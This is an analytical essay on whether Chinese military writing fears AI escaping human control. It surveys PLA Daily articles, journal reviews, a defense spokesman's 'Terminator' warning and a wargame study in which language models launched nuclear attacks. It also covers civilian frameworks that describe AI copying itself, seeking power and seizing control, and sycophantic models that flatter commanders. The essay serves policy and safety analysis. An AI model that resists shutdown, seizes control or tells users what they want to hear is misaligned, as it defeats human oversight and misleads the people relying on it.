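The PLA has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so its many warnings about control come from newspaper articles, specialist journals and government spokesmen. Most describe faults that engineers already know about, but a few are vague enough that they could refer to an AI escaping human control.

### A year of theory articles in *PLA Daily*

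Some American experts have suggested that Chinese military theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, checked this in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) by examining every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 articles.

Of the 370 articles, 132 discussed military AI. Takagi puts 40 of them under decision-making, 27 under unmanned weapons, 14 under influencing what people think and feel, and 10 under keeping track of the battlefield. Most of this writing is about what AI could do for the PLA, but Takagi found that many authors also named dangers:

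- Unmanned weapons may go out of control and act against their operators' intentions.
- Bias in the training data, whether accidental or deliberate, may make a system malfunction.
- Unmanned weapons make an unintended first strike more likely.
- Military operations may move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates into a war nobody intended.
- A system with no ethics, no empathy and no understanding of the laws of war may get out of control in a complex battle and kill innocent people indiscriminately.

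Takagi doesn't count how many authors raised each danger, so the 27 articles on unmanned weapons are not 27 warnings about them.

The first danger sounds most like an AI escaping control. But Takagi's paraphrase could also describe a drone that misidentifies its target, since that drone also acts against its operator's intentions. The original Chinese might not settle which is meant if the authors wrote *shikong*, as seems likely. Escalation could happen without any machine failing. To prevent indiscriminate killing, the authors propose regulating AI's behavior and keeping a human in the loop, which assumes that the human's decision will still count.

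One article discusses causes in more detail. Its author wants to prevent flaws in the design and manufacture of unmanned weapons, and also sees a downside in "completely divorcing the weapon from human control". In Takagi's English, this phrase refers to people building or using a weapon that needs no operator, not to a weapon escaping control by itself. The author calls advanced technology a double-edged sword and wants the PLA to use it with its advantages and disadvantages in mind. This advice assumes that the PLA will keep using the technology.

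Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limitations, and that its points resemble those in American articles. The first conclusion seems right if it means that the dangers are well known and that editors let authors discuss them. The resemblance could arise because Chinese and American engineers use similar technology and discover the same problems separately. But PLA authors also borrow worries from American work, so some of the resemblance may come from copying. Either way, a list of dangers that matches the usual American one is poor evidence of a distinctively Chinese fear about AI.

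### What the hopeful authors describe

The most striking descriptions of powerful AI in Takagi's study are predictions rather than warnings. Some authors expect AI to control unmanned weapons that fight by themselves, find enemy weaknesses that people would miss, and use tactics that defy human common sense. They expect it then to "upgrade itself at high speed", creating situations that existing theories of war can't easily explain. Some foresee AI taking over battlefield decisions in stages, until only another AI could defeat it.

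In Takagi's account, some PLA writers forecast a system that improves itself and that people no longer understand, and they present it as a way to win. People who worry about AI escaping human control often begin with almost the same forecast. The PLA writers want the PLA to design the new form of war before its rivals do, and Takagi does not report them discussing whether the PLA could still stop such a system.

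Under DoD Directive 3000.09, testers look for emergent behavior because it could be dangerous. Some PLA authors hope for it in drone swarms, because a swarm of simple machines might develop a collective intelligence that none of them has alone. These authors may still care about control, but they don't treat unpredictability as a fault in itself.

Other authors are more skeptical. They argue that AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity", and that people will remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. The singularity usually means the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress runs beyond human understanding. These authors' reassurance therefore applies only until then, and they don't say who would rule the battlefield afterwards.

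In Takagi's material, most of the warnings are about AI that isn't good enough, and most of the forecasts of very capable AI are optimistic. An author who feared escape would have to both forecast very capable AI and warn about it.

### Doubts in the specialist journals

The specialists whose work Bresnick reviewed were more specific about what might go wrong. Bresnick found their articles by searching CNKI, a Chinese academic database, for titles and abstracts that paired terms for AI with terms for weapons, deterrence or strategic stability.

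Openly criticizing the PLA can hurt a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA needs to make progress on it. This rule is sensible for sensors and data links but would work less well for control, because an engineer can recommend an off switch without believing that existing ones are inadequate. The search terms also favor articles about escalation, since an article on AI escaping its controllers would have turned up only if its title or abstract also mentioned weapons, deterrence or strategic stability.

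Bresnick lists 20 examples of concerns about whether AI systems are trustworthy. Eight are about explainability (可解释性), meaning whether people can follow how a system reached its result. Four are about predictability, three about reliability, two about robustness and security, and one about bias. Only two are about controllability. One is that the military should restrict its use of AI because of doubts about controlling it, and the other is that people may not be able to fully control AI systems, which "could endanger society".

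That last concern could include escape, so it matters who raised it. Bresnick's notes cite two sources, both about law. Du Jin's article in *Academic Exploration* is about crimes involving AI weapons, and Zhang Guyue's in the *Journal of Karamay* is about regulating such weapons under the laws of war. Neither journal's title suggests that it is a military publication. Bresnick does cite an article on losing control of AI by apparently PLA-affiliated authors, but for the danger that a conflict could escalate.

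Some of the concerns are also borrowed. Five of the 20 examples draw on an article by Zeng Zilin about how the American military has pursued AI (美军推进人工智能军事应用的举措、挑战及启示). Its title mentions "implications", presumably for China, so Zeng may well have thought the PLA had the same problems. But these five examples partly describe the United States, so they are not fully independent evidence of Chinese worries.

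Some Chinese specialists write that an autonomous weapon can't be fully evaluated because nobody can test it in every possible scenario. Others complain that trials are expensive and possibly dangerous, and that China lacks standards for them. China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades, and exercises don't match the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data is still on paper.

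To address these problems, they propose common standards, better simulations and dedicated test sites. They also want manufacturers to test each component before anyone connects it to a larger system. A drone, for example, would have to pass tests alone and then as part of a swarm. Bresnick reports no proposal to test whether a system would try to avoid being switched off. These authors think the PLA can't yet be sure that its AI will work, which is very different from thinking that the AI might act against the PLA.

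Most of these articles predate ChatGPT, and some of the writers described AI as "weak", suited to narrow tasks and poor at reasoning. Much more capable systems have appeared since, so the fact that these articles don't mention AI escaping is little evidence of what the same people believe now.

### Definitions, a textbook and a missing rulebook

In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution study, Kania (2020) found no known Chinese parallel to Directive 3000.09 and no public PLA policy on testing autonomous weapons. A limited number of Chinese experts were only beginning to study the risks. Kania thought the PLA was fairly pragmatic about safety, but worried that it could rush untested weapons into service to catch up with the United States, or make mistakes because it lacks recent combat experience.

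By 2011, the PLA's official dictionary included the term "AI weapon" (人工智能武器), defined as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania notes that Chinese military writers refer to AI weapons or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than to "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). The preferred terms emphasize a weapon's intelligence rather than its independence from an operator. A warning that an intelligentized weapon may go out of control could therefore be about a drone that a person is flying.

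In the most suggestive text in Kania's study, Chinese diplomats told a United Nations group of experts in April 2018 that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They defined these weapons by five features: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, indiscriminate effect, "impossibility of termination", and "evolution". Evolution meant that the weapon learns from its surroundings, "expanding its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

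The definition describes a machine that nobody can stop and that outgrows what people expected of it, which is close to an escaped AI. But such a machine might be impossible to stop simply because it was designed without an off switch. Kania points out that no military appears to want a weapon that its operators can never terminate. A ban defined this way would have let China support the movement against autonomous weapons while continuing to develop the kinds that armies do want. I think this is the likelier explanation for the definition, though the delegation must at least have thought of such a machine to describe it. It did so a year before PLA specialists put a self-evolving superintelligence on their 2019 list of problems.

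The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* should be better evidence of the PLA's own position. The PLA's National Defense University prepared it, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force translation series, calls it a capstone document on Chinese military strategy. The series' English version is a machine translation, so a phrase like "loss of control" needs checking against the Chinese.

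In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) finds two kinds of control in the textbook, both about who commands whom. The first is the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, including how they adopt AI. The second is centralized command, with AI used to speed up decisions instead of delegating them to junior commanders. Mayer infers that Chinese AI will have to be politically reliable, perhaps with ideological filters on its training data or answers.

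Mayer also writes that the Chinese approach treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, but cites a 2024 journal article for this, not the textbook. Mayer mentions no warning in the textbook about an AI escaping its operators' control. This is weak evidence that the textbook contains none, because Mayer could easily have left one out of a five-page essay that was mainly about other questions.

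*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study by the American research organization CNA, suggests that the PLA does not want tight control everywhere. It found that most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command at the strategic level but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. An officer could therefore sincerely insist on human command and still approve of a drone that picks its own targets.

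### An AI that agrees too readily

PLA authors have since turned to problems with language models. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article described models that endorse blatant errors over facts, and called this a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems.

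The article's explanation is sound. Developers train many models partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a commander already favors an attack at dawn and asks an AI to compare the options. A sycophantic model may overrate the dawn attack and neglect the alternatives, and its answer will look to the commander like independent confirmation. The article warned of "information cocoons", miscalculation, needless losses and collateral damage.

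This is a more sophisticated worry than most of those from 2023, because it doesn't require a malfunction. The model does what its training rewarded, which isn't what its developers wanted. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had the same problem, but it resisted correction, while a sycophantic model abandons even a correct answer when the user disagrees. The danger is that the commander relies on the model while the model repeats the commander's views, so nobody checks the facts.

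Machines that flatter commanders are also a politically safe subject. The newspaper could publish an article criticizing them, but Lim found nothing in the same newspaper about officers who flatter commanders out of fear of a purge.

PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), published in November, discusses uncertainty in AI-assisted command. It grants that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but argues that uncertainty remains embedded in every link of the chain of command "in a more concealed way" (以更为隐蔽的方式). This claim is about what commanders can know, and someone who did not fear AI escaping human control could readily make it.

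### "Technological runaway"

On 11 March 2026, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, gave the most dramatic Chinese warning of the year. He was answering a reporter's question about American demands that AI companies allow the military unrestricted use of their technology, and about the US military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. The demands arose from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, as AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) shows.

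Jiang named four bad choices: militarizing AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, giving it too much influence over decisions about war, and letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. Jiang warned that these could lead to 技术失控 (*jishu shikong*), literally "technology going out of control", and could even bring about the disasters in the American film *The Terminator*, in which AI-controlled robots fight humans.

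China's Ministry of National Defense published the answer, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ. The English translates *jishu shikong* as "technological runaway", which sounds more like science fiction than the Chinese. It also adds a requirement that people control all relevant weapon systems, while the Chinese has only the looser principle that people should take the leading role (由人主导) in military uses of AI.

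The added clause restated an earlier position. In November 2023 another spokesman had said that weapon systems should stay "forever under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下), according to the Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). China's government repeated the principle in a later submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which also calls for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Listing "reliable" and "controllable" separately suggests that the drafters, like the White House, considered them different properties. It doesn't suggest that the drafters expected an AI to resist control.

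The reference to *The Terminator* has no such history in these statements, and not every official outlet used it. *"Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications"* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated the warning about AI going out of control but did not mention the film.

Jiang made the comparison while criticizing the United States, and an American film about killer machines was an obvious choice for that purpose whatever the ministry believed. The same comparison in an internal lecture to weapons designers would be strong evidence that somebody senior took escape seriously. Suppose the chance that a spokesman would make it while criticizing the United States is 50% if China's military leaders take escape seriously and 40% if they don't. A reader who initially put the probability that they do at 20% should then raise it only to about 24%. These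 figures are illustrative, but it's hard to think of plausible ones that would change the result much.

### The warnings under the five questions

The table applies the five questions to these warnings. "Unclear" means that the statement, or Takagi's or Bresnick's summary of it, doesn't contain a clear answer.

| Warning | Cause | Works against correction? | Spread of harm | Present or future AI | Remedy | Best reading |
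|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons act against operators' intentions (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably present | Unclear | Leaves escape open |
| Biased training data (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | Accidental or deliberate bias | No | Unclear | Present | Unclear | Unreliability |
| Unintended first strike (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | Use of unmanned weapons | No | War | Present | Unclear | Unreliability or escalation |
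| Fighting outruns politics (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | Speed | No | War | Present or near future | Unclear | Escalation |
| Indiscriminate killing (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | No grasp of law or ethics | No | Civilians | Present | Regulation, human in the loop | Unreliability |
| Flawed weapons cut off from people (*PLA Daily*, 2023) | Design, manufacture, removal of human control | No | Unclear | Present | Better design, cautious use | Unreliability |
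| Untrustworthy systems (journals, 2020–22) | Opaque models, poor data, enemy interference | No | Friendly troops, civilians, possibly a great-power war | Present | Standards and testing | Unreliability |
| People can't totally control AI (journals, 2021–22) | Unclear | Unclear | Society | Unclear | Restrictions on use | Leaves escape open |
| Weapons that evolve and can't be terminated (UN, 2018) | Learning, and no means of stopping them | Unclear | Indiscriminate | Future | Ban on use | Leaves escape open |
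| Sycophancy (*PLA Daily*, 2026) | Training on human feedback | No | Troops and civilians | Present | Countermeasures | Unreliability and deference |
| Technological runaway (defense ministry, 2026) | Unrestricted American use | Only in the film | Possibly all humanity | Future | Human primacy, UN governance | Leaves escape open |

Five of the eleven warnings could be about unreliability alone, if that includes systems that learned the wrong thing in training. The warning about sycophancy is one of these, though it also involves people trusting the answers too much. Two other warnings are wholly or partly about escalation, which better-behaved machines would not necessarily prevent.

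The remaining four could be read as warnings about escape, but mostly because they are vague. They omit either what would cause the loss of control or whether the machine would resist being stopped. Such vagueness is very little evidence that the writer believed in escape. The vaguest warnings also come disproportionately from people outside the PLA's weapons programs, namely diplomats, a spokesman and writers on law. The writers closest to the engineering, in Bresnick's journals, describe specific faults and ask for specific tests.

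The 2023 warning about operators' intentions is the exception most worth re-examining, because it appeared in the army's own newspaper and several authors may have made it. Its meaning would be clear if any of those articles had stated whether the operator could still recall the weapon. A PLA article from January 2025 directly addresses whether people could control AGI, and its author had to address what happens when the system is smarter than the people giving it orders.

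## The PLA article that asks whether people could control AGI

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. In it, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng ask whether people could supervise a machine more capable than themselves, but they don't answer. Their article still comes much closer to the idea of escape than a 2023 warning in the same newspaper that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions.

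### The authors and the column

Rong and Hu both work at the College of Joint Operations of the PLA's National Defense University. The university answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order awarding Hu a merit citation. By 2020, users of the PLA's education platform had played his audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times.

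These details come from the article's translator, who posted an annotated English version in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The translator concludes that when Hu writes about AGI in *PLA Daily*, "it is not futurism". Hu probably took the subject seriously, since he has spent years building software that simulates war and has professional reasons to think about what such software can and can't do.

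The article appeared on page 7, in the Military Forum (军事论坛) section, as part of a column called "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观), which had run to more than 70 installments by April 2023. The paper's editors must have found the question acceptable for the whole army to read. But a forum page is for discussion, and one installment of a column doesn't set policy.

### The argument

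The article first rejects the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. It predicts that AGI will react faster and know more than people and, more importantly, speed up science and technology. It argues that the PLA should treat AGI as a priority.

They then ask whether AGI will make war disappear. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so a machine with better judgment might prevent some of them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they expect it to create new uncertainty, which they call an "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and unpredictable and nobody has practical experience with it. Leaders might also become overconfident because its predictions are so good. If AGI favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first, which makes war more likely. And because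 AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, some countries would very likely field AGI weapons before they were ready.

The third question is whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent. The article expresses doubt, because deterrence depends on human judgment, while AGI acts quickly, lacks empathy and leaves little room for maneuver. It also describes a dilemma: a country would lose much of the deterrent effect if it denied AGI the authority to fire, but granting that authority would let machines decide who lives and dies. The passage on controlling AGI comes at the end of this discussion.

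Next they consider whether AGI would change the nature of war. Drawing on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they suggest that a machine that has mastered language could change what people believe, and that people might even worship it. But they conclude that war would still mean forcing an enemy to submit. Finally, they ask whether AGI could overturn the theory of war, and answer that it can't grasp war's practical side.

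The article ends with advice to embrace AGI boldly while remaining cautious and strengthening oversight. Its top two priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI, and they do not include preventing the PLA's own AGI from escaping.

### What the authors assert and what they only ask

The passage on control is six sentences long in English. Rong and Hu suppose that AGI may one day surpass people and ask, "Will we then be unable to supervise and control it?" They report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They add that some research teams, which they don't name, believe people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. Then they repeat the question and call it "worthy of deep reflection".

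| Subject | What Rong and Hu write | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI's opacity and unpredictability | Both are inherent and will add to the uncertainty of war | Assertion |
| Immature AGI weapons | Countries will very likely use them | Assertion |
| Human control | AI must remain subject to it | Assertion |
| Human values | AI must be "aligned" with them | Assertion |
| Control of the more intelligent by the less intelligent | There is no known case | Hinton's view |
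| Supervision of superintelligent AI | People may be unable to do it | Unnamed researchers' view |
| Authority to fire | Can people hand it to AGI? | Question |
| AGI that surpasses people | Can people truly control it? | Question |

A person could accept everything in the first four rows without believing that AI could escape human control. An opaque and unpredictable system may still obey an order to shut down. The article gives two reasons why AI must stay under human control. One is that people may misuse it in moments of passion or impulse. The translator finds this logic strange, with some justification, because it uses human weakness to argue for human control. The other is that people train AI, so it will never be free of bias and will always need oversight. Neither reason is that AI might resist control.

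The article borrows Harari's line that computers don't need to send killer robots, because they can get people to pull the trigger. The main worry here seems to be human enemies with a powerful propaganda tool. The sentence before the line is about "those with malicious intent" using AGI to control a population's will to fight, and the sentence after it is about deepfakes and falsified drone footage. Out of context, the line could describe an escaped AI that manipulates its controllers.

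The question about control is different because it attributes the problem to the system's own superior ability. That makes the meaning fairly clear whether or not the Chinese uses the word *shikong*. The article doesn't explain how people would lose control. It doesn't describe an AGI deceiving its operators, copying itself or disabling an off switch, and it doesn't state whether an AGI would work against correction. By the five questions, the cause is AGI's ability, the system is a future one, and the remedies are oversight and alignment.

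Rong and Hu answer most of their other large questions but leave open whether people could control AGI. The text is consistent with three explanations. They may not know the answer. They may have had an answer they couldn't print, because *PLA Daily* insists that human commanders will keep the final authority over AI, and a flat "no" would contradict that. Or they may have wanted a dramatic end to the discussion of deterrence.

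### Whether "AGI" means AGI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". General-purpose AI could be an ordinary language model that a factory uses for both scheduling and customer service. A Chinese plan to develop 通用人工智能 may therefore be a plan to build human-level machines or to spread existing AI through the economy.

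Western analysts have disagreed about Chinese policy partly for this reason. In October 2025, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The translator objects that Johnson relied heavily on policy documents that use the ambiguous term, and that much of this evidence fits general-purpose AI better.

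The translator thinks Rong and Hu's article avoids the ambiguity between AGI and general-purpose AI. The article puts "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term on first use, then uses only the English acronym, which doesn't normally mean general-purpose AI. The editor's introduction also describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang, the column's editor, uses the Chinese term without the acronym, and the translator renders it there as "general-purpose AI".

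This settles the translation, but the authors still use "AGI" loosely. Early on, they treat large models as a sign of "future AGI", but later they call large language models "a representative form of AGI", as though AGI already existed. So when they call AGI unpredictable, they could be describing the chatbots of 2024. The ambiguity matters less for the question about control, which explicitly concerns a future AGI that surpasses people.

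### The wargame they credit to Cornell

The only experiment in the article appears just before the question about control. Rong and Hu write that in wargaming research at Cornell University, large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even in a neutral posture. The study is real, but nobody from Cornell wrote it. It is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Institution's wargaming program. One of them, Jacquelyn Schneider, later commented on the false report about the Chinese ship. The translator explains that the paper first appeared on a website that Cornell hosts, and that journalists often credited it to the university.

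In each simulation, the researchers had one language model play all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model summarized the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models through each of three scenarios ten times. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the third, which they called neutral, with no such event.

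"Neutral" described the opening situation, not the countries' posture. The researchers gave some countries the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it, so the players had reasons for conflict from the start. Rong and Hu's wording suggests that models turned to nuclear weapons despite a neutral stance. The translator calls their citation accurate but makes the same mistake. So do Morris and Gao (2025), who write in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter on Chinese military affairs, that the models had instructions to act neutrally.

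The results also varied greatly between models. In the neutral scenario, they were as follows:

| Model | Average nuclear attacks per simulation | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude-2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 20.4 | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues reported it separately because companies don't normally deploy such models. Its written reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Only two other models used nuclear weapons, both rarely, and GPT-4 and Claude-2.0 didn't use them in any of the three scenarios.

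"Suddenly" is a fair description, since some simulations became more than 50% more escalatory in a single turn and the researchers found no reliable pattern. But they presented the study as a proof of concept, and all five models date from 2023 or earlier. They also deliberately left people out of the simulated decisions, so nobody tried to overrule a model and the study can't show whether one would have resisted. It supports Rong and Hu's claim that AI is unpredictable, but provides almost no evidence on whether people could control an AGI.

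### How much the article reveals

The translator argues that the article shows that the PLA's official discussions include serious thought about AGI as a "profoundly abnormal technology". The best evidence is that Rong and Hu reject the idea that AI is only "enabling" (赋能), the usual word in Chinese economic policy for technology that improves existing industries. The government used the word again that August in its AI+ Action Plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, so Rong and Hu were arguing against a common view in their own government. Western specialists who doubt that Beijing is pursuing AGI have mostly studied civilian documents, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defense sector.

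The article is good evidence that people at a leading PLA institution had thought about AGI. Its translator goes further and writes that it seems wrong to assume such thinking is absent from China's "uppermost echelons". Professors who teach senior commanders may influence them, but the article doesn't show that any commander read it or agreed with it.

The article is even weaker evidence of a belief that AI could escape human control. The authorities it names are nearly all Western, including Blainey, Hinton, Harari and the supposed Cornell researchers, and it cites no Chinese experiment. The passage on control relies mostly on Hinton. The article goes a little beyond its sources by itself asking whether people could control AGI and by calling for oversight, but it proposes no test or rule for a Chinese system. Because it largely repeats other people's warnings, it should only modestly change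 a reader's view of what China's leaders believe.

Morris and Gao, who were among the first Western analysts to notice the article, treated it as a contribution to a debate about deterrence. They summarized its warnings about speed, lack of empathy and unintended escalation, and discussed it alongside an article by other PLA-affiliated researchers, who expected AI to strengthen deterrence by improving perception and signaling. They left out the question about supervising a more capable AI. That is understandable in a monthly newsletter, but it also suggests that two specialists didn't consider the question central to the article. Given the article's priorities, they were probably right.

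### What PLA authors wrote about afterwards

The translator saw no follow-up to the article's discussion of AGI. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned instead to practical subjects, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two months after Rong and Hu's article, *PLA Daily* warned about AI "hallucinations", false statements in language models' output that read as fact. Its later articles on models that flatter their users and on uncertainty in command were also about whether officers can trust AI output.

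A broader RAND survey, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of them were about using AI to find and attack targets faster. The RAND team found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency", one of several risks that Western specialists often discuss.

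They offer three possible reasons for this. PLA researchers may lack interest in these risks or not appreciate them. The researchers may discuss the risks only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may think that civilian safety researchers should deal with some of the risks.

The study's methods are another reason for caution. Most of its 16 journals publish engineering research, such as papers on radar, where AGI is unlikely to come up. Many don't provide full text online, so the team sometimes had to work from abstracts. The team found little about escalation, although Takagi had found that danger discussed in *PLA Daily* theory articles from 2023, and Rong and Hu discuss it at length. The team also found no articles specifically about making military AI politically reliable, and suggested that the PLA may take this for granted. The Party certainly cares about political reliability,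 so a subject's absence from these journals is weak evidence that no one in authority cares about it.

### Civilian frameworks that name loss of control

China's civilian authorities have been much more explicit. Four months before Rong and Hu's article, TC260, a national standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework's list of ethical risks ends with AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes a form of escape in which an AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans".

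Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. China Daily quotes its new warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and then compete with humanity for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that, in an appendix, the drafters put human control first among their principles for trustworthy AI and call for people to keep the final say. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control", assuming, as the Pentagon does in its requirement for deactivation, that these controls will work.

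The framework isn't binding, but it is better evidence of belief than a speech to foreigners. Experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, partly because the first version quickly led to Chinese technical standards. But they also think Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that the main purpose of its binding AI rules has been to control political content.

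Even these documents use "loss of control" in several senses. TC260's first version also applies the phrase to systems that fail because of improper use or outside attack. The second version includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning the risk that terrorists acquire it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research center in Beijing, finds no established definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing. The civilian warning about escape is clear only because it describes what the AI would do.

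Human control of AI has continued to gain attention in civilian policy. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), May 2026 guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to be able to block improper behavior. That July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The remark matters to the PLA because Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, but he could have meant either unreliable AI or AI that escapes control.

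### If military authors rarely name it

The civilian frameworks discuss AI seizing control, so the PLA's near-silence is less likely to come from Chinese officials in general being unaware of the idea or from a complete ban on printing it. Rong and Hu could have cited a Chinese government body on the subject, but they cited Hinton.

There may still be a narrower taboo against officers warning that the PLA's own AI might escape. Such a warning would suggest that the Party could lose control of part of its army, which is far more sensitive to write in the Central Military Commission's newspaper than a regulator's case for regulating companies whose AI might escape.

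The PLA may also regard the subject as somebody else's job, as Wang and colleagues suggest. If so, the near-silence of its journals is little evidence that its leaders don't believe AI could escape control. The United States has a similar division of labor, since Congress, not the Pentagon, wrote the clause about overriding advanced AI. But we can't attribute the civilian view to the PLA either, because the people who drafted the framework don't command troops and the PLA has not publicly adopted their scenario.

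Leaving the subject to civilians creates a practical problem for the PLA if it deploys models from companies like DeepSeek, because any tendency to resist correction would come with the model. An officer who relied on the military press for advice would have read about hallucinations, flattery and poor data, but would have found little about what to do if the system didn't accept an order to stop.

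## Reasons for keeping humans in command that do not depend on fear of escape

The same officer would have read repeatedly that the final decision belongs to a human commander. Chinese military writers have at least five reasons for wanting people in command that do not depend on fear of what machines might do without them, and some of these reasons predate computers. Such statements alone therefore do not show that the PLA has this fear.

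### Five grounds for human command

The most central reason in *PLA Daily*'s case is legal and moral responsibility. Someone has to answer for a killing, and a program can't be held legally responsible. According to a 2025 article that Lim cites, AI can't settle who holds command authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. In March 2026, the defense ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned first that unrestricted military AI would erode the ethical limits on war and people's accountability for it, and then about technology going out of control.

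A different argument is that people make better decisions than AI. On 31 December 2024, three weeks before Rong and Hu's article on AGI, *PLA Daily* published an article on why AI can't replace commanders. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) summarizes its reasoning. Commanders respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within the limits of its algorithms and rarely produces anything original. AI also lacks self-awareness, so it can't reflect on its own actions and improve its plans as a commander would.

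The *PLA Daily* author thinks AI isn't self-aware enough to command, which is nearly the opposite of a fear of escape. TC260's civilian framework, by contrast, treats an AI that becomes self-aware as a danger.

The argument from judgment also gets weaker as AI improves, and the claim about originality is already harder to defend than it was in 2024. In the 2023 articles that Takagi studied for NDU Press (2025), some PLA writers tied the human role to the limits of AI at the time and expected machines to take on more decisions in phases. In the first phase, a commander could ask a language model trained on ancient wars which of them resembled the present one.

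Other writers were already impatient with human judgment. In May 2021, an author wrote in *PLA Daily* that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The author put the time from observing to acting at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost in real time.

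Officers also have their own standing to protect. If software plans the battle and picks the targets, an army may need fewer colonels and pay less attention to the ones it has. Officers are unlikely to argue this openly, so the evidence is indirect. Lim points out that defending the commander's prerogatives is also a way to defend the professional officer corps, whether against algorithms or political actors. The 2025 article on command authority can be read this way. Xi's purges have given officers more reason to defend their standing, since barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders, by one estimate that Lim cites. But *PLA Daily* was already insisting on human command in 2018, so the argument can't have originated with the recent purges.

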